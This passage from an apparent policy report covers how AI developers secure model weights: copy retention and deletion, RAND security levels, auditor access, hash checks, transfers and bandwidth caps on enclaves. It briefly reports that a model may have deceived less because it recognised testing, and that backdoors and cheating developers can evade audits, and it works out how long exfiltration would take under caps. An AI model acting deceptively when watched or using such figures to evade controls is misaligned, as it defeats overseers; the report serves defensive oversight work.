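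| Kind of copy | Keep until | What researchers give up | Copies left 30 days after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery checkpoints | Six newer ones exist; at the end, keep the last | Returning to an arbitrary hour of the run | 1 |
| Weekly milestones | The run ends; then keep three, weights only, for a year | Resuming training from the middle | 3 |
| Backups | A backup of the final state replaces them | Little | 1 |
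| Research variants | 30 days after last use, unless the owner renews | Repeating an old experiment at once | 4 |
| Evaluation copies | The test team signs off its results | Quick follow-up tests | 1 |
| Internal-use copies | A newer version replaces them | Comparison with the old version | 10 |
| Staff workstations | Never allowed | Local debugging | 0 |

The schedule cuts the number of copies from 57 to 20 and the storage from 349.5 TB to 64 TB. The number of places falls only from eight to five, and all of that reduction comes from clearing the workstations. The shorter retention periods still help because investigators have fewer files to account for after a break-in, and a later storage migration has fewer old checkpoints to copy elsewhere.

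Half of the remaining copies are on internal-use servers, and a retention period won't remove them while staff need the model. The developer could run the model on fewer servers, though staff would then wait longer at busy times. It may also ask whether some departments could use the previous model instead of the unreleased one.

Reducing a milestone from 14 TB to 2 TB saves storage, but it leaves a usable copy that is easier to carry away. Research variants offer a better saving, because many kinds of fine-tuning can produce a small file of changes, called an adapter, instead of a complete new set of weights. Twenty adapters and one shared base model take little more space than the base model alone, and the adapters do not work without the base model.

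The most serious objection to short retention periods is that they make research harder to reproduce. A researcher who wants to know when a dangerous ability first appeared needs checkpoints from the middle of training. The developer can keep the code, settings and order of the data, but repeating a run from these is expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights. This is why the schedule keeps three milestone checkpoints. If a study needs more, its leader can request an extension before the deletion date, and the developer can weigh the study's value against the risk of keeping the copies longer.

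### Deleting a copy and checking that it is gone

The developer has to suspend deletion of any weights that an investigation needs. US agencies recommended this exception in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In other cases, the developer first disables the checkpoint's key for a short period, perhaps a week, so that anyone who still depends on the file will notice and object. It then destroys the key and all its backups and deletes the file.

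Storage systems often keep older versions, snapshots and automatic replicas that an ordinary delete command leaves in place. Destroying the encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, but any copy that someone decrypted or re-encrypted with another key will survive. Old drives are another risk, and RAND describes unwiped storage devices in the rubbish as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

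Someone other than the person who deleted the copy should try to restore it from each backup system and search the storage for its fingerprint. They should also look up any copies made from it, which have their own register entries. The entry for the deleted copy should stay in the register, with the date and the names of both people. The check can show that the known copies are gone, but it can't prove that nobody made an unrecorded one. The process puts almost no burden on researchers, apart from the occasional mistaken deletion, and the waiting period should catch many of those.

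### RAND's framework for SL3

SL3 covers insiders, so it is a natural target for these internal controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching it. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and aimed them at 31 attack routes it rates as highly feasible. A developer can introduce the controls in stages, and RAND designed them to take six to 12 months to implement.

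In the 2024 RAND benchmark for the same level, the controls that most affect copies are central storage, restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, constant automated monitoring for unusual behaviour, manual checks and decoys. A decoy can be a false checkpoint with an attractive name, which takes little effort to make. No researcher has a reason to open it, so any attempt to read it should be investigated. The benchmark also requires two independent layers of security around the weights, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the other.

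In the example, a developer that started implementing the 2026 framework on the first day of its 12-week training run would finish roughly three to nine months after the run ended. By then, open-weight models might be able to do much of what the new model could do. The developer should have the controls in place before training starts or, if it can't, begin with the ones that affect copies directly. It can start a register of copies, delete copies from workstations and reduce the number of people with read access without waiting for new hardware. RAND (2024) found that centralising copies and reducing the number of authorised people were not widely implemented but were feasible within a year.

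### The EU Code and the two state laws

The Code's security commitment applies throughout a model's life, including training, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules for the most advanced models would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

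A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the change in the report it gives the EU's AI Office about the model. This flexibility is sensible, since a rule about storage chips may suit one data centre and not another. The weakness is that the report is not due until the model goes on the market, when most of the copies in the inventory already exist. A model that the developer uses only internally may never have a report.

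The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Before claiming this exemption, a developer should compare the two models skill by skill, not by an overall score.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027.

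Neither state law prescribes a copy register, encryption or a retention period. California makes the developer's own description binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises to register every checkpoint therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer wording avoids. A developer may redact the published version to protect its security. The EU Code is much more useful for designing an internal procedure.

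### What developers promise and what reviewers found

Developers' public security commitments vary widely. Some promise to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made none. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) records that several developers have promised to give access to weights only to people whose jobs require it, and that Anthropic requires more than one person to authorise access to the systems on which it develops and deploys its frontier models. Both commitments govern people's access, so a developer could meet them without knowing how many copies of its weights it has.

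*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for criminals and eventually for states. The paper gives this developer 0% on the criterion that every risk threshold should have a matching quantitative threshold for containment, because the developer's security targets contained no numbers.

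That score measures the document, and the developer's actual security may be better or worse. The condition is a problem either way, because by the time tests show that a model is dangerous, its weights are already in the training store, the backups and probably several research variants. If the developer then needs six to 12 months to reach SL3, it may release the model before the protection is ready.

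Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether a company has its copies under control. A developer could help by publishing numbers such as how many people can read the weights, how many unregistered copies its last independent scan found, and how many copies are past their deletion date. These numbers would be of little use to a thief, and a reviewer could compare them from year to year.

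## Giving auditors and government testers access

An outside auditor can answer most questions about a model without taking a copy of its weights. The weights can stay on the developer's machines while the auditor sends prompts, reads the model's internal computations or even retrains it. A copy elsewhere is useful in a few cases, mainly when the tests are secret or when the auditor has to consider that the developer might be trying to cheat.

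### Four ways to test a model

Kembery and colleagues list four main styles of access, taken from earlier work by Bucknall and Trager: sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying.

Sampling means sending prompts and reading the answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested two unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the interface's biological content filter switched off. Using only hosted access, SecureBio found that the model beat every human expert's score on its tests of expert biological knowledge.

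Sampling is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of catching it, and a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. These odds assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Testing may never reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

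Inspecting a model means reading its activations, the intermediate values it computes. For example, an evaluator can record activations while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a small classifier on them to tell true statements from false ones. If the classifier outputs "false" when the model writes that it followed its instructions, the evaluator has a reason to investigate but not proof, because the classifier makes mistakes.

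Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts don't. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or may have it and not use it. To check, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few dozen solved examples and repeat the test. If the score rises more than that little training could plausibly explain, the model probably had the skill already. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning access as grey-box access, which gives an evaluator limited use of a model's internals.

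Modifying a model means changing its internal state or weights directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was concerned that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have shown little deception because it recognised that it was being tested. To check for this, an evaluator can look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and run the tests again. If the model then deceives more often, the first result was too favourable.

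| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Copy outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice build a weapon? | Sampling, with filters off | No |
| Could a customer's fine-tuning remove its refusals? | Fine-tuning through an interface | No |
| Does it have a backdoor, or abilities that tests miss? | Inspecting and modifying | No |
| Is the deployed model the one the auditor tested? | File fingerprints from the developer's machines | No |
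| Are the weights well guarded? | Site visits, logs and staff interviews | No |
| How does it perform on classified tests? | Sampling that the developer can't observe | Perhaps |
| Would the findings hold if the developer were cheating? | White-box access and checks on the hardware | Perhaps |

### Where the testing happens

Auditors can run the same test in several places, and the place determines how much they depend on the developer. The ratings below are rough judgements.

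| Arrangement | Depth | Independence | Theft risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (API) with safeguards removed | Sampling, and whatever else the interface offers | Low: the developer can see the prompts and end the session | Low |
| Evaluator on the developer's premises | All four styles | Medium: the evaluator can question staff but uses the developer's systems | Low to medium |
| Secure remote environment | All four in principle, fewer with current tools | Medium to high: the developer can't see the tests | Low if the hardware protection works |
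| Copy at a government facility | All four styles | High, for that version of the model | Highest |

The main danger of an unfiltered API is misuse, as happened in an incident at Anthropic that did not involve auditors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. Access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, but if the contractors had taken a copy, Anthropic could not have shut it off.

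A deeper interface also carries some risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can see a model's activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) may be able to reconstruct part of the model, or even its weights. The developer can reduce this risk by running the evaluator's analysis alongside the model and releasing only the results.

A developer can give evaluators more access on its premises because it can supervise them more closely there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that evaluators working inside a developer can have deeper access under stronger security controls. Besides temporary accounts, Charnock and colleagues recommend escorts and personnel screening, which other industries already use. These safeguards do little about what evaluators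 remember, and someone who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

In a secure remote environment, the developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted tests. A protected processor decrypts both, runs the tests on the model and releases only the agreed results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use. This method would suit secret tests well if it worked at full scale.

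### Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

An audit is of little use if the developer sells a different model from the one tested. A cryptographic hash, the file fingerprint that also helps find stray copies, lets an auditor check that the two models are identical without keeping a copy of either. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any existing computer. The developer can safely publish the fingerprint because nobody can work out the weights from it.

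The auditor runs the hashing program on the weights before testing and records the result in the audit report. The auditor or a colleague later runs the same program on a production server, on a date the developer did not choose, and compares the results. Hashing a 2 TB file takes about 33 minutes if the server reads 1 GB per second. If the model is split across many files, the auditor can hash each one and then hash the list of hashes.

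If the developer runs the later check alone, it could repeat the old fingerprint. To prevent this, the auditor can choose several random numbers while on the premises and hash each one together with the weights. The auditor takes away the numbers and hashes, which come to a few kilobytes, but no copy of the model. Later the auditor sends the developer one of the numbers, and the developer can calculate the matching hash only by using the full file. Each number works only once. The auditor has to compute the hashes on a machine the developer can't monitor, or the developer could record them too.

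A correct answer shows only that the developer still has the file. The server could be using different weights to answer customers, and ruling that out requires attestation, the hardware's signed proof of which software it is running. The hash also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so the auditor has to test a quantised version separately or watch the conversion.

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, any of which can change its behaviour. The auditor can add the configuration files to the hashed list, but the developer may change them every week. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against judging a company by its most visible model when it has others, including internal research models and special versions running in customers' data centres. An auditor can't use a hash to find models it has not been told of, or to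 learn how many copies exist.

A statistical signature covers part of this gap. The auditor records how often the model gives particular answers to a set of prompts, then sends the same prompts to the public service and compares the two patterns. This tests what customers receive, though it may miss small changes. A dishonest developer that recognised the auditor's prompts could also send them to the audited model and send everyone else's prompts to a different one. Using both methods makes cheating harder, since the developer would have to keep the old file and disguise the new model's answers.

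### Assurance levels and the access they require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. RAND's security levels instead rate the protection around a copy of the weights. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon after publication.

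| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Cost | Feasible from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; output scores | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
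| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, data and deployment settings; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways of cheating |

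The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. None of the four levels requires the auditor to take away a copy of the weights. Even at AAL-4, where the auditor needs to inspect the weights, they can do so on the developer's machines if they can trust the hardware. The higher levels depend at least as much on staff interviews, decision records and accounts of computing use as on the weights.

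"Grey-box" is used as inconsistently as "white-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logits (the scores a model gives each possible next word) in black-box access at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. A contract should therefore list the exact data and operations the auditor can use.

### Matching access to the group that needs it

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that each developer publish a Responsible Access Policy. The developer would make a table of access styles and user groups, test what each pairing makes possible, and commit in advance to conditions for granting and withdrawing access. In one of their examples, a government AI safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning through an API, and the public gets a chat interface.

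Giving the institute the weights fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal, because Kembery and Reed urge particular caution with access that a developer can't take back, and weights are the clearest example. Under a policy of this kind, the first question should be whether the institute could run the same tests on the developer's machines. If it could, its public mandate alone doesn't justify giving it a copy.

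Charnock and colleagues base the level of access on the model rather than on the group testing it. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in ability, and white-box access when the jump is exceptional or the release depends on the result. This takes less work than assessing every group separately, but it also needs a rule about which evaluators to trust, because one with poor security is a risk with any model.

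Evaluators also need enough time to write new tests, without which even unlimited access is of little use. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This promise doesn't settle whether evaluators can copy the weights, because in a well-run company most employees can use a model but only a few can copy its weights. The answer depends on which employees' access the evaluators are given. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests giving them the same access as a member of the developer's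 internal risk-assessment team or of the team responsible for the system under test.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, largely follows this suggestion. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, under terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Neither that article nor CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions weights, but NDTV reports that model architecture is off limits. Since a weights file can reveal much of the architecture, METR probably can't read the file. The restriction also means the arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which lets the auditor examine anything.

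Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its post lists model checkpoints and source code among the resources assessors may receive, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights, so the assessors could get copies. METR's and Apollo's projects sound narrower, since both are forms of hosted access. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will send queries to intermediate checkpoints,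 according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Goodfire will go deeper, using its own software to analyse model internals. OpenAI's description, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not specify whose machines will run that software. If it runs on OpenAI's machines, the weights can stay where they are, but OpenAI still has to check the outside code that runs beside them. If it runs on Goodfire's, OpenAI will have created another copy of the weights to protect.

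Most critics of OpenAI's programme want access to people and records, not weights, so the company could meet most of their objections without letting anyone else copy a model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Apollo can speak only to approved staff and that OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

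Commercial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people on 18 September, states that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Giving Accenture a copy of the weights would not remove that conflict of interest.

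### What governments can ask for

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models' cyber abilities. National security agencies write a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to the first trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

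The federation's account doesn't specify whether "available" means hosted access or a copy. The framework that would settle this was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments. The government has a reason to keep a classified benchmark's prompts from the developer, so a request for a copy of the model, or for a protected machine, would not be surprising.

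The civilian tester, formerly CAISI and now called CAISSI, relies on voluntary cooperation. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that CAISSI's predecessor signed agreements in 2024 to receive access to major models from both companies before and after release. That wording also leaves open whether access could include weights. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent publications.

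The United Kingdom's AISI also tests models under voluntary agreements, but these did not guarantee it access in 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing in September. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities considered them secure. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release, which NDTV Profit described as a reversal of the US policy. Narayan said AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. These reports cover access to models before release, but not whether AISI receives weights.

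The European Union has firmer legal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

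Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its phrase "other suitable technical means" seems broad enough to cover white-box tests on the developer's premises, but it is much less clear that the office could demand a copy to take away. The office would have to explain why inspection on site was not enough. The Code of Practice instead covers the access developers give their own outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires "appropriate" access without defining the term.

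### Whether auditors should hold their own copy

The argument for giving testers their own copy of the weights is that testers who use a model hosted by the developer depend on the developer at every step. The developer can read the prompts, learn what the tests measure and train the next model to pass them. It could also substitute a better-behaved checkpoint, or end the session when the results become embarrassing. Researchers who want to repeat a test a year later may find that the developer has withdrawn the model. Testers with their own copy can repeat and vary their experiments without asking the developer.

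However, each copy gives thieves another target, and a government institute that collected models from several developers would be an unusually attractive one. Under the earlier illustrative figures of a 1% yearly risk of theft and a security value of $1 billion, a 30-day loan adds about $0.8 million in expected loss, close to the price of an AAL-2 audit. A year-long loan adds $10 million. Month-long loans to three institutes add about $2.5 million in total, not counting the risk in transit. The 1% figure may be too low, because a tester with CAISSI's budget would have to keep out states that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation.

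Holding a copy also gives testers less independence than its supporters suggest. They still need hashes and signatures to check that the developer is selling the same model. The copy comes without the filters and tools that surround the public version, and testers may need the developer's help to run it. In September 2026, a copy of the previous Mythos model would not have let AISI test Mythos 5.1. AISI needed access to each new model, which only an agreement or a law can guarantee.

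The case for giving testers a copy depends on how likely the developer is to cheat and how much the tester must hide from the developer. Ordinary safety audits are better done on the developer's premises. For classified tests, the parties could first try using a machine in the developer's building that the tester controls and the developer can't monitor. The weights would stay on site, and guards could check that the tester didn't leave with a storage device. The developer would have to trust that the machine doesn't leak the weights, so both sides should inspect it before it is sealed.

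If a government still needs a copy at its own facility, the developer should lend it one named version for a fixed number of days, for use on machines with no outside connection. The developer and the tester can each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither can start the model alone. Both can check the file's hash when it arrives. When the loan ends, they should destroy the key and wipe the machines that held the decrypted weights.

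## Moving weights between sites

A developer may need to move weights when it opens a second data centre, changes its storage supplier or lends a model to a government laboratory. Every move begins with copying the file, so for a while the model exists in at least two places. The copy may also travel over cables or in vehicles that belong to someone else. If nobody erases the original afterwards, the developer has one more copy to guard.

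### The order of work

The steps below suit a move between two of the developer's own sites. They also suit a loan to another organisation if a contract requires the recipient to carry out its share of the steps.

1. State why the weights have to move. The person asking names the work planned for the new site and explains why the old site can't do it. Often it is enough to send the job to the weights and return the results. If the new site already has the base model, the developer can send only the fine-tuning changes, as an adapter.
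2. Check the destination's security level. It should be at least as high as the source's. Someone other than the person asking should confirm the level from a recent inspection that included the backup systems.
3. Get approval from two people. They approve one file, identified by its hash, for one destination and a fixed period.
4. Encrypt the file with a new key, so that a leak during the move doesn't expose other copies.
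5. Send the file, then send the key by a different route. The key holders release it only after the destination has confirmed that the encrypted file arrived complete.
6. Verify the hash of the decrypted weights against the one the two people approved. If they differ, stop and find out whether the cause is a fault or tampering.
7. Update the copy register with the new location, key and responsible person. The sender should open the entry when the file leaves, so that a lost shipment shows up as an entry nobody has closed.
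8. Erase the source copy, or record why it stays and when that reason expires.

Erasure comes last because a developer that erased the source first and then found the new file damaged could lose the model.

A physical drive carrying the file is another copy, and the key should never travel with it. If a courier loses the drive, the developer destroys the key and restarts the transfer with a new key. Staff at the destination should first check the drive on a separate machine, because someone may have put malicious software on it in transit.

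### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents any employee, however senior, from starting a transfer alone. Thiergart and colleagues adopt this control from NIST's catalogue for their draft SL5 standard, and require one of the two people to hold the highest of five staff clearance levels whenever the operation involves weights. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to collude.

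An approval form provides little protection if an administrator can copy the file without one. Split knowledge is a stronger method. The system builds the decryption key from two random numbers and gives one to each approver. Neither approver can learn anything about the key from one number, so neither can decrypt the weights alone. The developer loses the key if either number goes missing, so it may prefer a scheme with three parts, any two of which can rebuild the key.

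At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.1% a year per person, 20 administrators who can each take the weights alone create a yearly risk of about 2%. Requiring two of them to cooperate lowers the risk to about 0.02%. The real improvement is probably smaller, since a recruiter may approach several colleagues, and an honest approver may approve a request from someone they trust without checking it. The second approver should therefore see the hash, destination and expiry date on their own device. An AI agent working for the first approver shouldn't count as the second person.

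The control also slows urgent work. The two approvers may be asleep or unreachable when a fire threatens the only data centre with a copy. To prepare for this, the developer can approve in advance an emergency move to one named backup site.

### Keeping the overlap short

Copying the file is usually the quickest part of a migration. A 2 TB file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10 Gbit/s connection and about half an hour to hash. The overlap, when both sites hold the weights, lasts much longer if staff start preparing the destination only after the file arrives. They should set up accounts, processors and monitoring first, and rehearse the move with a dummy file of the same size.

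The developer can also end the overlap in two stages, as in this illustrative schedule:

| Time | Source site | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Usable copy | Encrypted file arriving, no key |
| Next 24 hours | Usable copy | Usable copy under test |
| Following week | Encrypted copy, no key on site | Usable copy in service |
| Afterwards | No copy | Usable copy |

During the week listed in the third row, the developer can still go back to the source if the destination fails, but a thief at the source would get only an unreadable file. When the week ends, the developer can destroy the old key without affecting the new copy, which has its own key.

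With the earlier illustrative figures of a 1% yearly risk of theft and a security value of $1 billion, one day with two usable copies adds about $27,000 in expected loss. Forgetting to erase the source copy adds about $9.9 million over a year. A public service may need a longer overlap while customers move gradually, and each extra week adds about $190,000. That may be worth accepting to avoid an interruption, but the approval should still set an end date.

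### The draft SL5 standard

A non-profit task force released version 0.1 of its draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, in March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and processors. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors to the draft include security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

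The design has an outer network and, within it, one or more weight enclaves. The outer network has no connection to the internet but can span several facilities, including city offices. Encrypted links join these facilities, and each link has at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The outer network helps with a problem Thiergart raised in her 2025 talk, that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

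A weight enclave is an isolated network that holds the only systems with direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and studying the model's internals all happen there. The enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and staff can't write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that don't need the weights happen in the outer network.

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A developer can build several, but it may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, and transfers too large for that limit have to go on encrypted physical media. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transport but doesn't list them.

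The bandwidth cap is there in case the other defences fail. An attacker who controls every program in the enclave still can't send data out faster than the hardware allows. The draft leaves each developer to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

### What a bandwidth cap can do

The time a thief needs to send out a file at the full rate of the cap is:

time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ cap in bits per second

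A 2 TB model contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 Mbit/s takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. The 4-bit version of the same model takes a quarter of that time.

| Cap | 2 TB (16-bit version) | 0.5 TB (4-bit version) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |

The developer should set the cap on outbound traffic according to the smallest version of the model worth stealing, because a thief who controls the enclave can compress the weights before sending them. The developer also needs to monitor the traffic. At 10 Mbit/s, a security team that notices the theft after a week can stop most of the 2 TB file from leaving, but the thief would already have all of the 4-bit version.

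It can be easier to choose the delay first and calculate the cap from it. For theft of the 4-bit version to take at least 90 days, the cap has to be about 0.5 Mbit/s. At 4 bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens a second, or some 320 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning a model generates before its answer, or sending out only the outline of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out in the outer network.

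The cap gives adapters little protection because they are small. At 10 Mbit/s, a 20 GB adapter can leave a site in about four and a half hours. This also makes it convenient for the developer to send an adapter to another site.

Capping the rate of outgoing data works much less well for a large public service. A service that sends out one million tokens a second at 4 bytes each produces 4 MB per second, or 32 Mbit/s. At that rate, it sends out 2 TB, the size of the model, in about 5.8 days. The developer can't set the cap below this rate without delaying customers. If peak demand is twice the average, the cap has to be 64 Mbit/s. On average, half of that capacity is unused, and a thief could use it to take the 2 TB file in about 5.8 days without slowing any answers.

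Spreading the service over ten enclaves would reduce the average output of each to 3.2 Mbit/s, and stealing 2 TB at that rate would take 58 days. But the developer would then have ten usable copies instead of one, and a thief who got into several enclaves could take a different part of the file from each.

The draft accepts this limit. Its cap relies on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, so a developer for whom this isn't true needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model's value comes mostly from internal work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether a model could answer prompts at all under SL5 as an open research question.

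In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, it announced preliminary caps of this kind on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It did not say what the limits were. Anthropic described them partly as an alarm, because unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish before being noticed. Since Anthropic serves a very large number of users, its limits are probably well above the 10 Mbit/s in the example.

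### Training one model at several sites

The rules for enclaves conflict with training a single model in several data centres, which a developer may want to do when no one site has enough power or processors. In the usual method, each site calculates gradients from its share of the data, and the sites combine them to adjust the weights before the next step. For a model with one trillion parameters, a full set of gradients at 16 bits is 2 TB, the same size as the weights. If a cap on the data transfer rate makes stealing the weights take 18.5 days, each exchange of gradients would also take 18.5 days.

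Low external bandwidth could also help countries check that a data centre isn't secretly taking part in a large training run, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their example, 128 processors have fast connections to each other but a slow one to the outside, which can carry text answers but not gradients.

The cap is a serious obstacle to training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their draft, or may need very different methods. In one speculative example they offer, sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A 12-week run would then have 84 exchanges. If each training step takes 30 seconds, a conventional run of that length has about 240,000 steps. Each site would therefore take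 nearly 2,900 steps on its own between exchanges, and the sites' versions of the model could drift apart.

The rule could change if long-distance connections prove safe enough. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such a connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several approved encryption devices in series. They ask for evidence and for new training methods. For now, a developer that expects to need SL5 should be wary of committing to a training plan that requires several sites.

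### What US export rules cover

Export law can apply to sending weights to another country and to giving a foreign employee access to them within the home country. The relevant US agency is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Three of the department's measures since January 2025 affect AI models or the machines that run them, but only the first controlled the weights themselves.

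| Measure | What it covered | Whom it affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
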